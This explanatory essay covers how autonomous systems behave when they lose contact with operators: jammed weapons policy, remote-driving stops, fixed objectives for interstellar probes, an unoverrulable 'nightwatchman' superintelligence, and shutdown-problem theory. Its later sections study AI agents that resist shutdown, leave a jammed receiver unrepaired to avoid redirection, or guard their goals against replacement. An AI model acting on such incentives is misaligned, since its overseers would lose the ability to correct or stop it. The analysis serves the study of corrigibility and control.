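For three misses, this comes to 1,110 contacts, or one false stop about every 46 days. For six misses, it comes to one about every 127 years. An operator with a thousand satellites on the six-miss lease would still have a false stop somewhere in the fleet about every 46 days.

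These estimates assume that contacts fail independently, which is rarely true in real outages. When a storm, a broken ground station or a jammer causes one contact to fail, the next will probably fail too. If the overall failure rate stays at 10% but a contact that follows a miss fails 80% of the time, an outage lasts five hours on average. The chance of three misses in a given window rises to $0.1 \times 0.8^2 = 0.064$, and the chance of six rises to $0.1 \times 0.8^5 \approx 0.033$, about 33,000 times the earlier estimate. Doubling the lease now only halves the chance of a false stop, and the revoked system still runs twice as long.

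Hostile jamming is worse than bad weather because the attacker can choose how long it lasts. An attacker who knows that the lease lapses after six hours can jam the link for six hours, and no calculation from the link's past reliability can rule that out.

Shared causes, such as a failure of the operator's own renewal service, also stop many systems at once. In December 2018, a certificate in Ericsson's network software expired without anyone intending to revoke it, which cut off mobile data for tens of millions of O2 customers in Britain.

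The length of ordinary outages and the time a fault takes to do lasting harm are better guides to setting a lease's term than an average failure rate. If outages are usually shorter than that time, the designer can set a term between the two. If they are often longer, no term will work well, and the designer needs a better link or a fallback gentler than a full stop. Permissions can also lapse in stages. For example, the system might finish its current job but accept no new one after three missed renewals, and withdraw after six.

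### What Directive 3000.09 requires

For a decade, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), included a rule for certain weapons that lose contact with their operators. If communications degraded or failed, the weapon was not to select and engage any target that an authorised person had not already chosen. The rule, in paragraph 4.c.(1), covered only semi-autonomous weapons on board unmanned platforms or integrated with them. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected, whereas an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself after activation.

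An armed drone could therefore complete an attack that its pilot had ordered before the jamming began, but could not look for another target. This is the "finish the approved task" fallback rather than a duty to stop. The clause was also not an absolute ban, because designers could ask three senior officials to approve a weapon that fell outside it.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) cancelled the 2012 text on 25 January 2023 and contains no equivalent of the clause, although copies of the old version remain online. Other provisions partly serve the same purpose.

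The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what commanders and operators intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. If jamming blocks that input, the weapon must end the engagement. The rule works like a lease, a permission that expires unless renewed, but it limits area as well as time. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, reads it to mean that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without limits of time and geography. He led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, which limited only time. The 2023 directive sets no figures, however, so a weapon that searches all day complies if its commander intended it to.

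A drone that switched to choosing its own targets when jammed would now count as having an autonomous mode. Unless it fell under one of the exemptions, it would need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The practical change since 2012 is therefore smaller than the missing sentence suggests, but the department has given up an explicit design requirement that an engineer could test against.

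The exemption for *operator-supervised* weapons is more worrying. These weapons can skip the senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as missiles and drones. By definition, operators must be able to step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon fails, and the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Taken literally, this means operators must be able to stop the weapon while an enemy is jamming it, but the directive does not explain how. The 2023 edition also dropped the condition that people be located with these weapons. Scharre points out that those people could have shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. Without them, a network link may now be the only way to stop some of these weapons.

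The directive's 2023 wording may not last. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). That deadline fell on 3 September, so anyone relying on the 2023 text should check for a newer version.

### The case for continuing under jamming

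Officers who want weapons to keep working without a link have a serious argument. If a weapon stops whenever it loses contact, the enemy can disable it by jamming, and a jammer may cost far less than the weapons it disables. In Ukraine, both armies routinely jam small drones. Engineers have responded by protecting the link with fibre-optic cable that the drone unreels behind it, and by adding software that locks onto a target the pilot has picked and flies the last stretch without the pilot's control. The problem is more acute for defensive weapons, because a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, and a gun that waits for a lost signal to return will probably not fire in time.

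The Department of Defense included this reasoning in its 2023 definition of failure. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, and "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

Objectors answer that the operator has information that the weapon lacks, and gains more as time passes, such as that the soldiers in the trench have surrendered, an ambulance has arrived, or the two governments have signed a ceasefire. Human Rights Watch (2023) would prohibit weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. It also criticises the 2023 directive for not defining an "appropriate" level of human judgment and for letting officials waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The new text dropped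 several mentions of "control", including a requirement to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". An unnamed defence official told campaigners that the department had removed the word for technical accuracy. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds.

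An enemy that knows a weapon becomes more independent when it loses contact can also jam the link and then feed the weapon decoys. Senator Ruben Gallego raised a similar concern in the letter that DefenseScoop obtained. He warned that friendly fire or civilian deaths could make the United States lose access to foreign bases, which gives adversaries a reason to provoke such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems.

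Much of this disagreement is about how long a weapon would continue without contact. The case for continuing is strong when a pilot has chosen the target and the drone needs another ten seconds to reach it, since very little can change in that time and a drone that breaks off has to come down somewhere anyway. The case is far weaker for a weapon that searches an area for hours, because the operator approved a type of target rather than a particular one, and the information behind that approval gets older with every minute of jamming. The distinction in the 2012 clause is roughly right, although information about a target the operator selected can also become outdated during a long flight.

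### Braking when a remote driver disappears

Automated road vehicles offer the best evidence on whether stopping is safe, because they stop among people who don't know why they have stopped. Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state such a vehicle should reach when it can no longer drive itself safely, usually a standstill with its hazard lights on.

*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun et al., 2026) examines cars that a person drives over a radio link. Many designs brake the car to a halt as soon as the link fails. The car cannot sensibly carry on, because nobody is steering it and ordinary driver-assistance features need a driver to supervise them. But the driver behind sees no red light, pedestrian or other reason to expect a sudden stop.

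The researchers took about 186,000 starting scenes, each with one vehicle following another, from drone recordings of a straight city street with a 50 km/h limit. They simulated a lost connection in the front vehicle, had it brake, and counted how often the vehicle behind hit it. The vehicle behind braked at up to 3.41 metres per second squared, which is between ordinary and emergency braking, after a reaction time that the researchers varied. They used two models of the driver behind, one that brakes at a constant rate and one that continually adjusts to the gap. Where the models' results differ, the table gives a range.

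| Reaction time of the driver behind | Collisions when the front car brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Collisions when it brakes half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8.1–8.7% | 1.1% |
| 1.5 s | 27.4–46.7% | 6.2–7.2% |
| 2.0 s | 49.0–73.1% | 19.1–35.0% |
| 2.5 s | 65.1–86.1% | 37.4–82.6% |

When both drivers braked harder, at 6.5 metres per second squared with a one-second reaction time, 10.25% of scenes still ended in a collision.

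These figures are not crash rates. Brettin and colleagues stress that many scenes are successive frames of the same two vehicles, and that they did not model how often links fail or how often another car follows closely. They also left out automatic emergency braking in the car behind, which would prevent some of the collisions. The bottom rows probably describe drivers who react slowly, because the literature they cite uses a reaction time of two seconds to cover the overwhelming majority of drivers. Still, the simulation shows, as intended, that an abrupt stop can itself be the hazard, so designers need to examine it before they call it safe.

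Braking gently lowers the risk of being hit from behind but raises the risk of hitting something in front. From 50 km/h, a car needs about 28 metres to stop at the higher braking rate and about 56 at the lower, with nobody steering over that distance. One proposed remedy is a *free corridor*. The remote driver's screen shows the path the car would follow if the link failed at that moment, and the driver has to keep that path clear, so the stop is part of the plan the driver has approved. This doesn't help much when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and a short corridor again requires hard braking.

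### Stopped vehicles that get in the way

A vehicle can also do harm by stopping, even if it hits nothing. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 11 publicly documented entries on failures of automated vehicles, including one about a delivery robot that blocked a fire engine. They argue that the minimal risk condition is based on the idea that less movement means less risk, which holds only if everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. In Austin in 2026, a driverless car reportedly stopped in the road near a shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to the scene, where three people were killed and 14 were sent to hospital. San Francisco's transport agency reported repeated unplanned stops in traffic lanes that held up buses and trams.

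The case closest to a lost link happened in San Francisco's North Beach district in 2023, when around ten robotaxis stopped at the same time and blocked narrow streets. Their operator, Cruise, blamed a music festival that had overloaded the mobile network. A cautious designer might have wanted each car to stop, but together the stopped cars obstructed the neighbourhood. Tandon and colleagues also describe cars that stopped abruptly during a power cut and left human drivers to swerve around them. A lease calculation that treats each vehicle's contacts as independent would not account for either event.

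Pulling over is not always safe. In 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over to the kerb with her still underneath.

A list of incidents cannot show how often stopping goes wrong, because the thousands of times a car pulls over and waits without trouble don't make the news. Several of the entries are failures to stop, including one in which a car drove off from a police check. The list does support the narrower conclusion that designers should judge a fallback by its effect on the street as well as on the vehicle.

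### Leaving the stopped state

A false stop would matter less if the system could easily start again. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) examines what has to happen after a privately owned car stops, and lists nearly 30 reasons why one might, including a long loss of its radio connection and shorter gaps in coverage. Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. A 2024 international standard always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes.

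The remote operator, who may have been idle for hours, must work out what is happening inside and outside the car, confirm that the original fault has gone, choose a safe way back into traffic and keep watching afterwards. Under German rules, the operator checks manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. In Switzerland, only a driver on the spot may move a vehicle that cannot get going by itself. Kröger and Brettin think remote operators are rather likely to make mistakes, at least until they gain experience, and find that existing rules barely describe the restart.

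The operator needs live data and a stable radio connection to do any of this, and a car that stopped because of a dead spot has lost both. It may sit there until someone drives out to it. Any system whose lease lapses during an outage faces the same problem, and nobody can be sent out to a satellite. So the lapse has to remove the agent's permission to act but leave the receiver, its power supply and the check on incoming renewals running, as a spacecraft's safe mode does.

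## Fixing the objective before departure

Safe mode and leases both rely on an operator's next message arriving in time to help. At Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, a probe would often receive that message too late. Getting an answer to a question would take more than eight years, so a probe that stopped at every surprise would spend most of its working life waiting. One school of design concludes that people must make corrections before launch. They set the system's goal, limit what it may do and what resources it may use, and verify that the finished software pursues the goal within those limits.

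Designers who fix the system's objective before departure are trying to prevent faults rather than correct them in time. Intruders cannot change the objective afterwards, but neither can the operators, so any mistake the designers miss is permanent.

The case for fixing the objective before departure is strongest for decisions that are both fast and irreversible. A badly planned engine burn on arrival can't be corrected by the time anyone on Earth learns of it. A survey that studies the wrong planet first wastes time, but operators can still redirect it nine years later, so distance alone doesn't require a fixed objective. In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, Hein and Baxter (2018) even imagine transmitting a newer AI at the speed of light to replace the one on a probe that has already reached its star.

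### How much a probe decides for itself

Andreas Hein, an engineer, and Stephen Baxter, a science-fiction writer, sort interstellar probes into four types. With each successive type, the people who launch the probe can specify less in detail.

| Type | What people settle before launch | What they leave to the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer | A detailed science programme for a star system already surveyed from afar | Faults, course corrections and the order of work among its sub-probes |
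| Philosopher | Broad limits, such as not contaminating other worlds | Which questions to study, how to test hypotheses and which sub-probes or replicas to build |
| Founder | The aim of a habitat fit for people, under strict safety conditions | The site, the design and perhaps the upbringing of the first colonists |
| Ambassador | A protocol for contact with another civilisation | How to interpret and answer beings that nobody has met |

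The Explorer is close to present spacecraft. Its designers could hard-wire the measures by which it ranks possible plans and never change them during the flight. Hein and Baxter expect it to do badly wherever its surroundings differ from its training data, and they express this with a measure of general intelligence from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel:

$$\Pi(\pi)=\sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T}\nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

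Here $V$ is how well the agent $\pi$ achieves goal $g$ in environment $\mu$ over a period $T$, and the weights $\nu$ and $\gamma$ reflect how likely each environment and goal is. They argue that for an Explorer, $\Pi$ approaches zero as the target system becomes less like our own solar system, but they assume this by setting the reward in unfamiliar environments close to zero. That assumption was reasonable for the image-recognition software of 2018 but is probably too pessimistic for today's general-purpose models.

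An Explorer's narrowness does make it easy to check, because engineers can list most of what it might do, but they can't do this for a Founder. The more a probe has to decide on the spot, the fewer of its choices a fixed objective determines. "Build a habitat for people" may be a good objective, but it gives almost no guidance on the choices that would matter most to the colonists, such as what values the machines that raise the first children should teach them.

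For the Philosopher probe, Hein and Baxter consider a *Gödel machine*, a theoretical program that searches for proofs that rewriting part of its own code would earn it more reward, and makes the change when it finds one. It may rewrite even the proof searcher or the utility function, the formula that adds up its rewards. Hein and Baxter conclude that such a probe could set its own goals, and they leave open how anyone could be sure that it would not do harm.

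The machine's freedom to rewrite its own goal is probably smaller than it sounds. It judges each rewrite by its current utility function, and a different goal will rarely score better by that measure. Soares and colleagues described the same incentive in an agent that resists having U replaced by U\*. In a probe with a fixed objective, this incentive helps the designers by preserving the goal when nobody is there to guard it, but it also preserves the goal if they chose the wrong one.

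People can verify the Ambassador probe before it leaves, but they cannot verify what it will meet. Hein and Baxter want a publicly debated protocol before any launch, to balance the opportunities of contact against risks such as revealing Earth's position to a hostile civilisation. They then argue from Löb's theorem, a result in logic, that the probe could not in general prove a more advanced alien AI safe, because the proof would take at least as much deductive power as the alien program has. This limit still allows proofs about particular programs, especially those that engineers wrote with checking in mind, but nobody would have written the alien program that way.

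### Machines that build copies of themselves

A Philosopher or Founder might also build more probes. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s how a machine could do this. It needs a set of instructions and two sub-machines. One copies the instructions without acting on them, and the other follows them to build both sub-machines:

$$I + M_a \to I, \qquad I + M_b \to M_a + M_b$$

Together they produce a complete second machine with its own instructions, which can do the same. If $I$ includes the goal, the copying step passes it to every descendant.

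Self-replicating probes are attractive because, as the physicist Frank Tipler pointed out, a civilisation would have to pay only for the first one, whose descendants could explore the galaxy using materials they found on the way. Nobody has built such a machine. Hein and Baxter note that existing self-copying robots assemble themselves from prefabricated parts, and that a useful version would need mines, factories and a great deal of computing power at each stop. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* is more optimistic. It describes a way to 3D-print neural-network circuitry from materials like those found in asteroids, and argues that self-replicating spacecraft are feasible and that the technology is on its way.

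Tipler used the idea to argue that no other technological civilisation exists in our galaxy, since its probes would be here by now. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that he had underestimated how fast such probes would multiply. They argued that unchecked probes would eventually consume much of the galaxy's matter, so a prudent civilisation would never build them and would try to destroy any it found.

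If a 1,000-tonne probe doubled without limit, the copies would outweigh all the stars of the Milky Way after about 116 doublings. Any builder would include a rule about when to stop, but that rule has to work in every copy, and a copy that loses it leaves more descendants than the copies that keep it. Sagan and Newman's argument is therefore quite strong as advice about what to build, but weaker as an explanation of why we see no probes, because it needs every civilisation to be prudent.

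### Whether copies can keep the same goal

Self-copying machines need not mutate as often as living things do, because engineers can make errors in digital information, unlike DNA, almost as rare as they like by storing more copies and comparing them. In 2015, however, the biologist Axel Kowald suggested that accumulated copying errors might explain why no alien probes have turned up.

Suppose that a goal and everything needed to interpret it fit into a billion bits, and that each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping during a voyage. On arrival, the probe takes a majority vote among its stored copies, bit by bit. With $n$ copies, an odd number, and a flip chance of $q$, the chance that the vote gets a bit wrong is about

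$$\binom{n}{(n+1)/2}\,q^{(n+1)/2}$$

The last column assumes 100 billion voyages, roughly one for each star in the galaxy.

| Stored copies | Wrong bits per voyage | New wrong bits in 100 billion voyages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 trillion |
| 3 | 0.003 | 300 million |
| 5 | 0.00000001 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 0.000000000000035 | 0.0035 |

With seven copies, the goal would probably reach every star in the galaxy without a changed bit. Real storage systems use codes that need less space. A probe can also compare a short digital fingerprint of the copy with the original's and scrap the copy if they differ, so most copying errors end in a failed reproduction rather than a mutant probe.

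As with leases, the numbers hold only if the copies fail independently. A burst of radiation can damage all seven copies together, and a faulty voting circuit can give the wrong result however many copies there are. The circuit also has to be copied correctly. These are difficult but familiar engineering problems, and random copying errors look like the most manageable threat to a fixed goal.

Error correction needs an original to compare with, however, and a probe that improves its design has none. Hein and Baxter cite the logician John Myhill's proof that a machine can build a successor better at proving theorems than itself, which builds a better one again. Because the successor is supposed to differ, a checksum can't show whether the new design still pursues the old goal, and someone or something has to judge that.

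Faithful copying doesn't help either if the goal was wrong at the start, because it spreads the same mistake to 100 billion stars. Testing before launch may not reveal the mistake. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. Its training score could not have shown that it was pursuing something other than the coin.

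A goal can also go wrong through reinterpretation, even if it is stored without error and the designers meant the right thing, when the system meets a case they never considered. A Founder probe might carry an order to protect human beings. Hein and Baxter discuss *pantropy*, the science-fiction idea of altering the human body to suit another world instead of altering the world. How the probe reads "human" determines whether the order covers the altered colonists or requires the probe to prevent the alteration. Similarly, a probe told not to contaminate living worlds may land on one whose chemistry some biologists would call alive and others would not.

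It may be hard to tell which of these has happened, since the wrong goal of the agent in the coin game also showed up only in new surroundings. But the remedies differ. More redundancy deals with copying errors, and better testing catches some wrong goals. Reinterpretation requires judgement after the new case has appeared, either by the probe or by somebody who can still send it an instruction.

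### An enforcing AI on every probe

The most ambitious recent proposal of this kind is Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (26 August 2026). Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from a future in which people settle other star systems and govern themselves as they please. One settlement could harm all the others. It might waste resources in a race to claim more stars, create suffering on an enormous scale, or destroy the universe, for example by triggering *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at the speed of light. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that a fully mature technology could trigger vacuum decay deliberately.

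No distant government could punish such acts in time. Historical empires held together with delays of up to about three months, the length of a voyage from England to Australia, but news from another galaxy can take millions of years. Enforcement therefore has to travel with the settlers. Each probe would carry an *artificial superintelligence* (ASI), an AI far more capable than people, with the narrow remit of a "nightwatchman", the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects its citizens and enforces their contracts. It would work roughly as follows:

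1. The rule applies from the first probe that could win a race for the stars or threaten everyone else. Slow probes that cannot copy themselves are exempt.
2. In the new colony, the nightwatchman keeps enough power to defeat any challenger. It monitors heavy industry and makes sure that any new ASI either shares its aims or cannot interfere.
3. It lets no probe leave without a copy of itself, and none that breaks the rules against racing.
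4. It audits computing and other resources for signs that somebody is planning to seize others' property, destroy the universe or create astronomical suffering.
5. Otherwise the colonists govern themselves. They may ask it to enforce contracts with distant partners, and it might collect taxes for public goods.

Forethought wants this to work with complete reliability, meaning that the expected number of failures over the whole future is far below one. It describes billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each, or at least $10^{15}$ systems. To keep the expected number of failures to 0.01, each nightwatchman could have at most a $10^{-17}$ chance of ever failing. Testing cannot show a probability that low, so the assurance would have to come from a mathematical proof that covers the hardware and the meaning of "suffering" as well as the code. Hein and Baxter's point about alien programs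 also makes Step 2 awkward, because a nightwatchman that cannot prove a cleverer newcomer safe would have to prevent anyone from building one.

The objective is not completely fixed. The nightwatchmen would accept new policies from legitimate authorities, for instance if everybody voted for another prohibition or a scientist discovered a new way to destroy the universe. How a nightwatchman would recognise a legitimate authority is part of the wider problem of authenticating updates. Voting would be slow, because ballots from the edge of the Milky Way would take about 50,000 years to reach a count at the centre, and the result would take as long to return. A warning about a new weapon would help only if it arrived before a local scientist made the same discovery. Forethought does not expect such warnings to be necessary, because people would probably have learned what physics allows before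 they left the solar system. It also accepts that the expansion of the universe will eventually put distant settlements beyond the reach of any message.

The colonists could observe their nightwatchman and speak to it without delay, but by design they could not overrule it. The authorities who could might be thousands of light-years away. If a harm developed quickly, nobody would be able to intervene in the colony's most powerful system in time.

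Forethought calls the plan a "lock-in event", a decision that later generations may be unable to undo. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress, while rogue actors will evade or rewrite one that is too thin or too easy to change. Forethought wants a long period of reflection before anyone settles the code. It also says it would probably oppose its own proposal without a guarantee that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code.

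Another risk it discusses is a bug that all the nightwatchmen share. Building them to different designs would help, but each extra design could introduce a flaw of its own. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 1% chance that every colony's guard fails. With ten, the chance that all of them fail is almost zero, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 9.6%. One code enforced by one kind of machine therefore cannot suit both vacuum decay and suffering. One design is better for vacuum decay, because a single failure anywhere destroys everyone. Ten are better for suffering, which doesn't spread between colonies, because they make a universal failure almost impossible while the expected share of badly guarded colonies stays at 1%.

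Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of space has carried galaxies so far apart that none can affect another. That would limit how long people live under surveillance, but as Forethought notes, it would do nothing about suffering within a galaxy.

### What the critics would leave open

The nightwatchman idea appears briefly in a supplement to AI Futures' *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to avoid a race and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* describes its plan as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction" and classes the space governance supplement as speculative analysis. Forethought also credits Avi Parrack, who described a similar system in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, and says that people at the former Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford had been thinking along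 these lines for some time. In the passage that Forethought quotes from the supplement, the nightwatchman only has to stop a colony from sending out probes to seize resources that belong to others. Forethought's version also forbids creating astronomical suffering and destroying the universe.

Even the smaller job of nightwatchman requires somebody to decide who owns what. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to the scenario's epilogue, in which wealth from before advanced AI turns into permanent claims on galaxies because people can sell their shares. On this argument, the owner of one galaxy would run out of the energy that sustains life about a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand, because of how wealth happened to be distributed in one decade. The paper's author thinks humanity would be lucky to get the rest of the plan, but a nightwatchman that enforced those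 claims perfectly would make this mistake irreversible.

The critic proposes either banning the sale of such shares or allocating only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and leaving each later shell to a future civic process. The supplement reportedly includes a similar idea, in which 10% of resources would be distributed at once, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium. Distributing resources in rounds lets people fix a faulty rule before the next round, which a single permanent grant would not allow. Others doubt that the rounds would stay fair, since people might copy themselves to claim more shares.

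A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* on the Effective Altruism Forum applies similar reasoning to expansion. The reader would raise people's resources tenfold, rather than give everyone a share of the reachable universe, then see what goes wrong and repeat this several times while everyone is still inside the solar system. This would expose many wrong rules while correction takes hours rather than millennia. It could not expose failures that appear only at great distances, such as the slow divergence of societies that rarely communicate.

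### When a revisable objective is worth the risk

A simple comparison helps to show what divides the two designs. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its inputs for a real probe. Let $p$ be the chance that the objective is wrong, $r$ the share of such errors that operators correct in time, and $h$ the chance that the system accepts a harmful update at some point in its mission. Suppose that an uncorrected wrong objective and a harmful update each cost the same amount, $L$. Ignoring the small chance that both happen, the expected losses are

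$$\text{fixed: } pL \qquad\qquad \text{revisable: } p(1-r)L + hL$$

The revisable objective is better when

$$p\,r > h$$

| Chance that the objective is wrong, $p$ | Share corrected in time, $r$ | Revisable is better if $h$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Distance mainly affects $r$, because operators catch fewer errors in time as delays grow. A forged command from a nearby transmitter remains just as dangerous. Careful verification before launch lowers $p$, which also weakens the case for an update channel because there is less left to correct.

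Operators can send harmful updates by mistake, as they did when an authentic update ended Viking 1's mission. A team that chose the wrong objective may also write poor corrections, so $p$ and $h$ are likely to rise together.

$h$ also grows with time. If the system has a 0.1% chance of accepting a harmful update in any year, the cumulative chance after 50 years is 4.9%, just under the 5% allowed in the first row. A designer could close the channel after some decades, once operators have found most of the early mistakes, but the probe would then face its least familiar circumstances without help.

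The most doubtful assumption is that a harmful update and a wrong objective cause equal losses. A harmful update is likely to be worse, because an attacker chooses it to do the most damage, while a wrong objective is an accident. If it does ten times as much damage, the condition becomes $p\,r > 10h$ and every threshold in the table falls to a tenth of its value. A ratio like that seems reasonable for a machine that can copy itself, and this difference in damage is the main reason to take fixed objectives seriously.

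### A fixed core, or no launch

Designers can decide whether to fix each instruction separately, by comparing how likely it is to be wrong with how much harm tampering could do. A probe's order of work is quite likely to be wrong, and tampering with it would do little harm, so it should stay open to revision. A limit on the number of copies a probe may build is much less likely to be a mistake, and an attacker who removed it could do unlimited damage, so it belongs in a core that no message can change. Spacecraft engineers already do something similar when they keep the first start-up code in read-only memory and leave the rest of the software open to updates.

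The weak point is the boundary between the fixed core and the parts that can be updated. An update might keep the limit on copies but reclassify the next thousand as "sub-probes". To prevent this, the core would have to define its terms, and each definition is another thing the designers may have got permanently wrong. A small core about physical quantities, such as mass, energy or the number of launches, is much easier to defend than one about suffering or property.

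Designers can also allow updates to add prohibitions but never remove them. Forethought's example of a vote works this way. A forged update could then paralyse a probe but could not make it do new harm, which considerably reduces the loss from a bad $h$. But a mistaken prohibition would be permanent, and paralysis might be the worst outcome for a Founder probe that keeps colonists alive.

Either design may still be too risky. With $p = 0.1$, $r = 0.1$ and $h = 0.01$, the fixed and revisable objectives both have an expected loss of $0.1L$. For a single Explorer, $L$ is little more than the price of the probe, and a mission with a one-in-ten chance of failure may well be worth flying. For self-replicating probes, $L$ could include everything within their reach, and then no plausible benefit to one generation justifies that risk. Sagan and Newman's advice not to build such probes therefore applies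 whether or not they copy themselves perfectly.

Waiting loses very little by comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the expansion of space carries about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year. A thousand years of checking would therefore lose one part in five million, which would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a permanently wrong objective by even a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. This argument for waiting holds only if everyone waits. Forethought warns that nightwatchmen sent later might never catch up with the probes that left without them, so anyone who expects a rival to launch has a reason to launch first.

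Developers face a smaller version of the decision when they publish a model's weights. Their own $r$ is then close to zero, and they can no longer revise the model. But the objective isn't fixed, because anyone with a copy can retrain it. The decision to publish is therefore the last point at which the developer has full control.

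## Building agents that accept and assist correction

A capable agent running a probe points the antenna, allocates power and carries out repairs, so it controls much of the equipment its operators would use to correct it. A lease can end the agent's permission to act, and a protective layer can cut its power, but neither can free a jammed antenna. A simple layer can work through a list of spare radios, as Cassini's timer did, but the agent has to handle anything the engineers left off that list. According to the fourth design view, the agent's own goals therefore have to favour correction.

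Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. Distant operators probably depend on this requirement more than on any other, yet much of the later work leaves it out. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) notes that his definition of a shutdownable agent does not require it to repair the shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, puts repair outside his scope. Both papers consider a working button and an agent that might tamper with it, but far from Earth the button may well break without any tampering.

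### Why indifference is not enough

An agent has reason to resist shutdown if shutdown lowers its score. Stuart Armstrong's *utility indifference*, proposed in 2010, compensates the agent for exactly what it would lose:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if no command arrives} \\ U_S + \theta & \text{if a command arrives} \end{cases}$$

$$\theta = E[U_N \mid \text{no command}] - E[U_S \mid \text{command}]$$

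Here $U_N$ scores the ordinary task, $U_S$ scores obeying the command, and $\theta$ is the compensation. Whatever the agent does, it expects the same total score with or without a command, so it gains nothing by blocking a command.

Suppose a probe's receiving antenna has jammed. The probe's expected score from its survey is 100 points if nobody interferes, and 20 if its operators redirect it. There is a 30% chance they would redirect it if they could reach it. Freeing the antenna would delay the survey and lower the score by 5 points.

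| | Leave the antenna jammed | Free it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goal | 100 | 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 20 = 72.5 |
| Utility indifference | 100 | 95 |

The probe with an ordinary goal has a strong reason to stay out of reach. Indifference removes that reason, but repairing the antenna would still lose the probe 5 points through delay, so the indifferent probe leaves the antenna jammed too. If the repair lost it no points, it would have no preference between repairing the antenna and leaving it jammed.

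Sometimes an agent's task gives it a reason to stay in contact with its operators. A probe rewarded for delivering data needs a working transmitter, and if one dish both sends and receives, the probe will keep it pointed at Earth. But it does not need a working receiver to deliver data, so it would rank the downlink above the uplink, the reverse of JPL's ranking.

### Thornley's theorems and Thorstad's reply

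Thornley asks when an agent would interfere with its shutdown button. In his model, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. His first theorem is that an agent that prefers the outcome with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing, while one that prefers the outcome with the button pressed will try to get it pressed. He assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences and prefers better chances of better outcomes. He also assumes that the agent cares about tampering only for its consequences.

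An agent with no preference about the button would avoid this result, but Thornley shows that it is hard to make such an agent useful. An agent might, for example, discover facts and prefer more of them to fewer. If it can discover zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one, there are 36 pairs of a short life with a long one. If its preferences also satisfy *completeness*, it can always rank two outcomes or call them exactly equal. An agent like this that regards three facts in a short life as equal to two in a long one must prefer four in a short life to two in a long one. It can therefore be neutral about at most six of the 36 pairs, and in the other 30 or more it cares whether it gets the longer life.

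Patience makes this worse, because a more patient agent will give up more now to avoid being shut down later. For example, an agent might prefer discovering five facts today and eight tomorrow to discovering six each day, and prefer six each day to six today followed by shutdown. It must then prefer five today and eight tomorrow to six today followed by shutdown, so it would give up a fact today to avoid shutdown tomorrow. An interstellar probe has to be very patient, since it may travel for decades before it does any of the work it was built for.

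Thorstad accepts most of these conditions for the sake of argument, but objects that the model leaves out the request itself. His dog drops things it has picked up on a walk when he asks, even though it would rather eat them. A shutdown request can change an agent's mind in two ways. The request is evidence that continuing may go badly wrong, so an agent that wanted to keep running may now expect a worse result from doing so. And if the agent cares at all about what people want, it will no longer be indifferent between obeying and tampering, because tampering now means defying a request.

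This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorem shows that agents would resist shutdown even on the brink of catastrophe. That conclusion also requires assuming that the agent cares very little about people's wishes, and Thorstad is right that somebody has to defend that assumption. The theorem still holds, though, and an agent with a badly mistaken goal might discount the warning. Thornley also doubts that developers could be confident they had trained an aversion to tampering that is general and strong enough.

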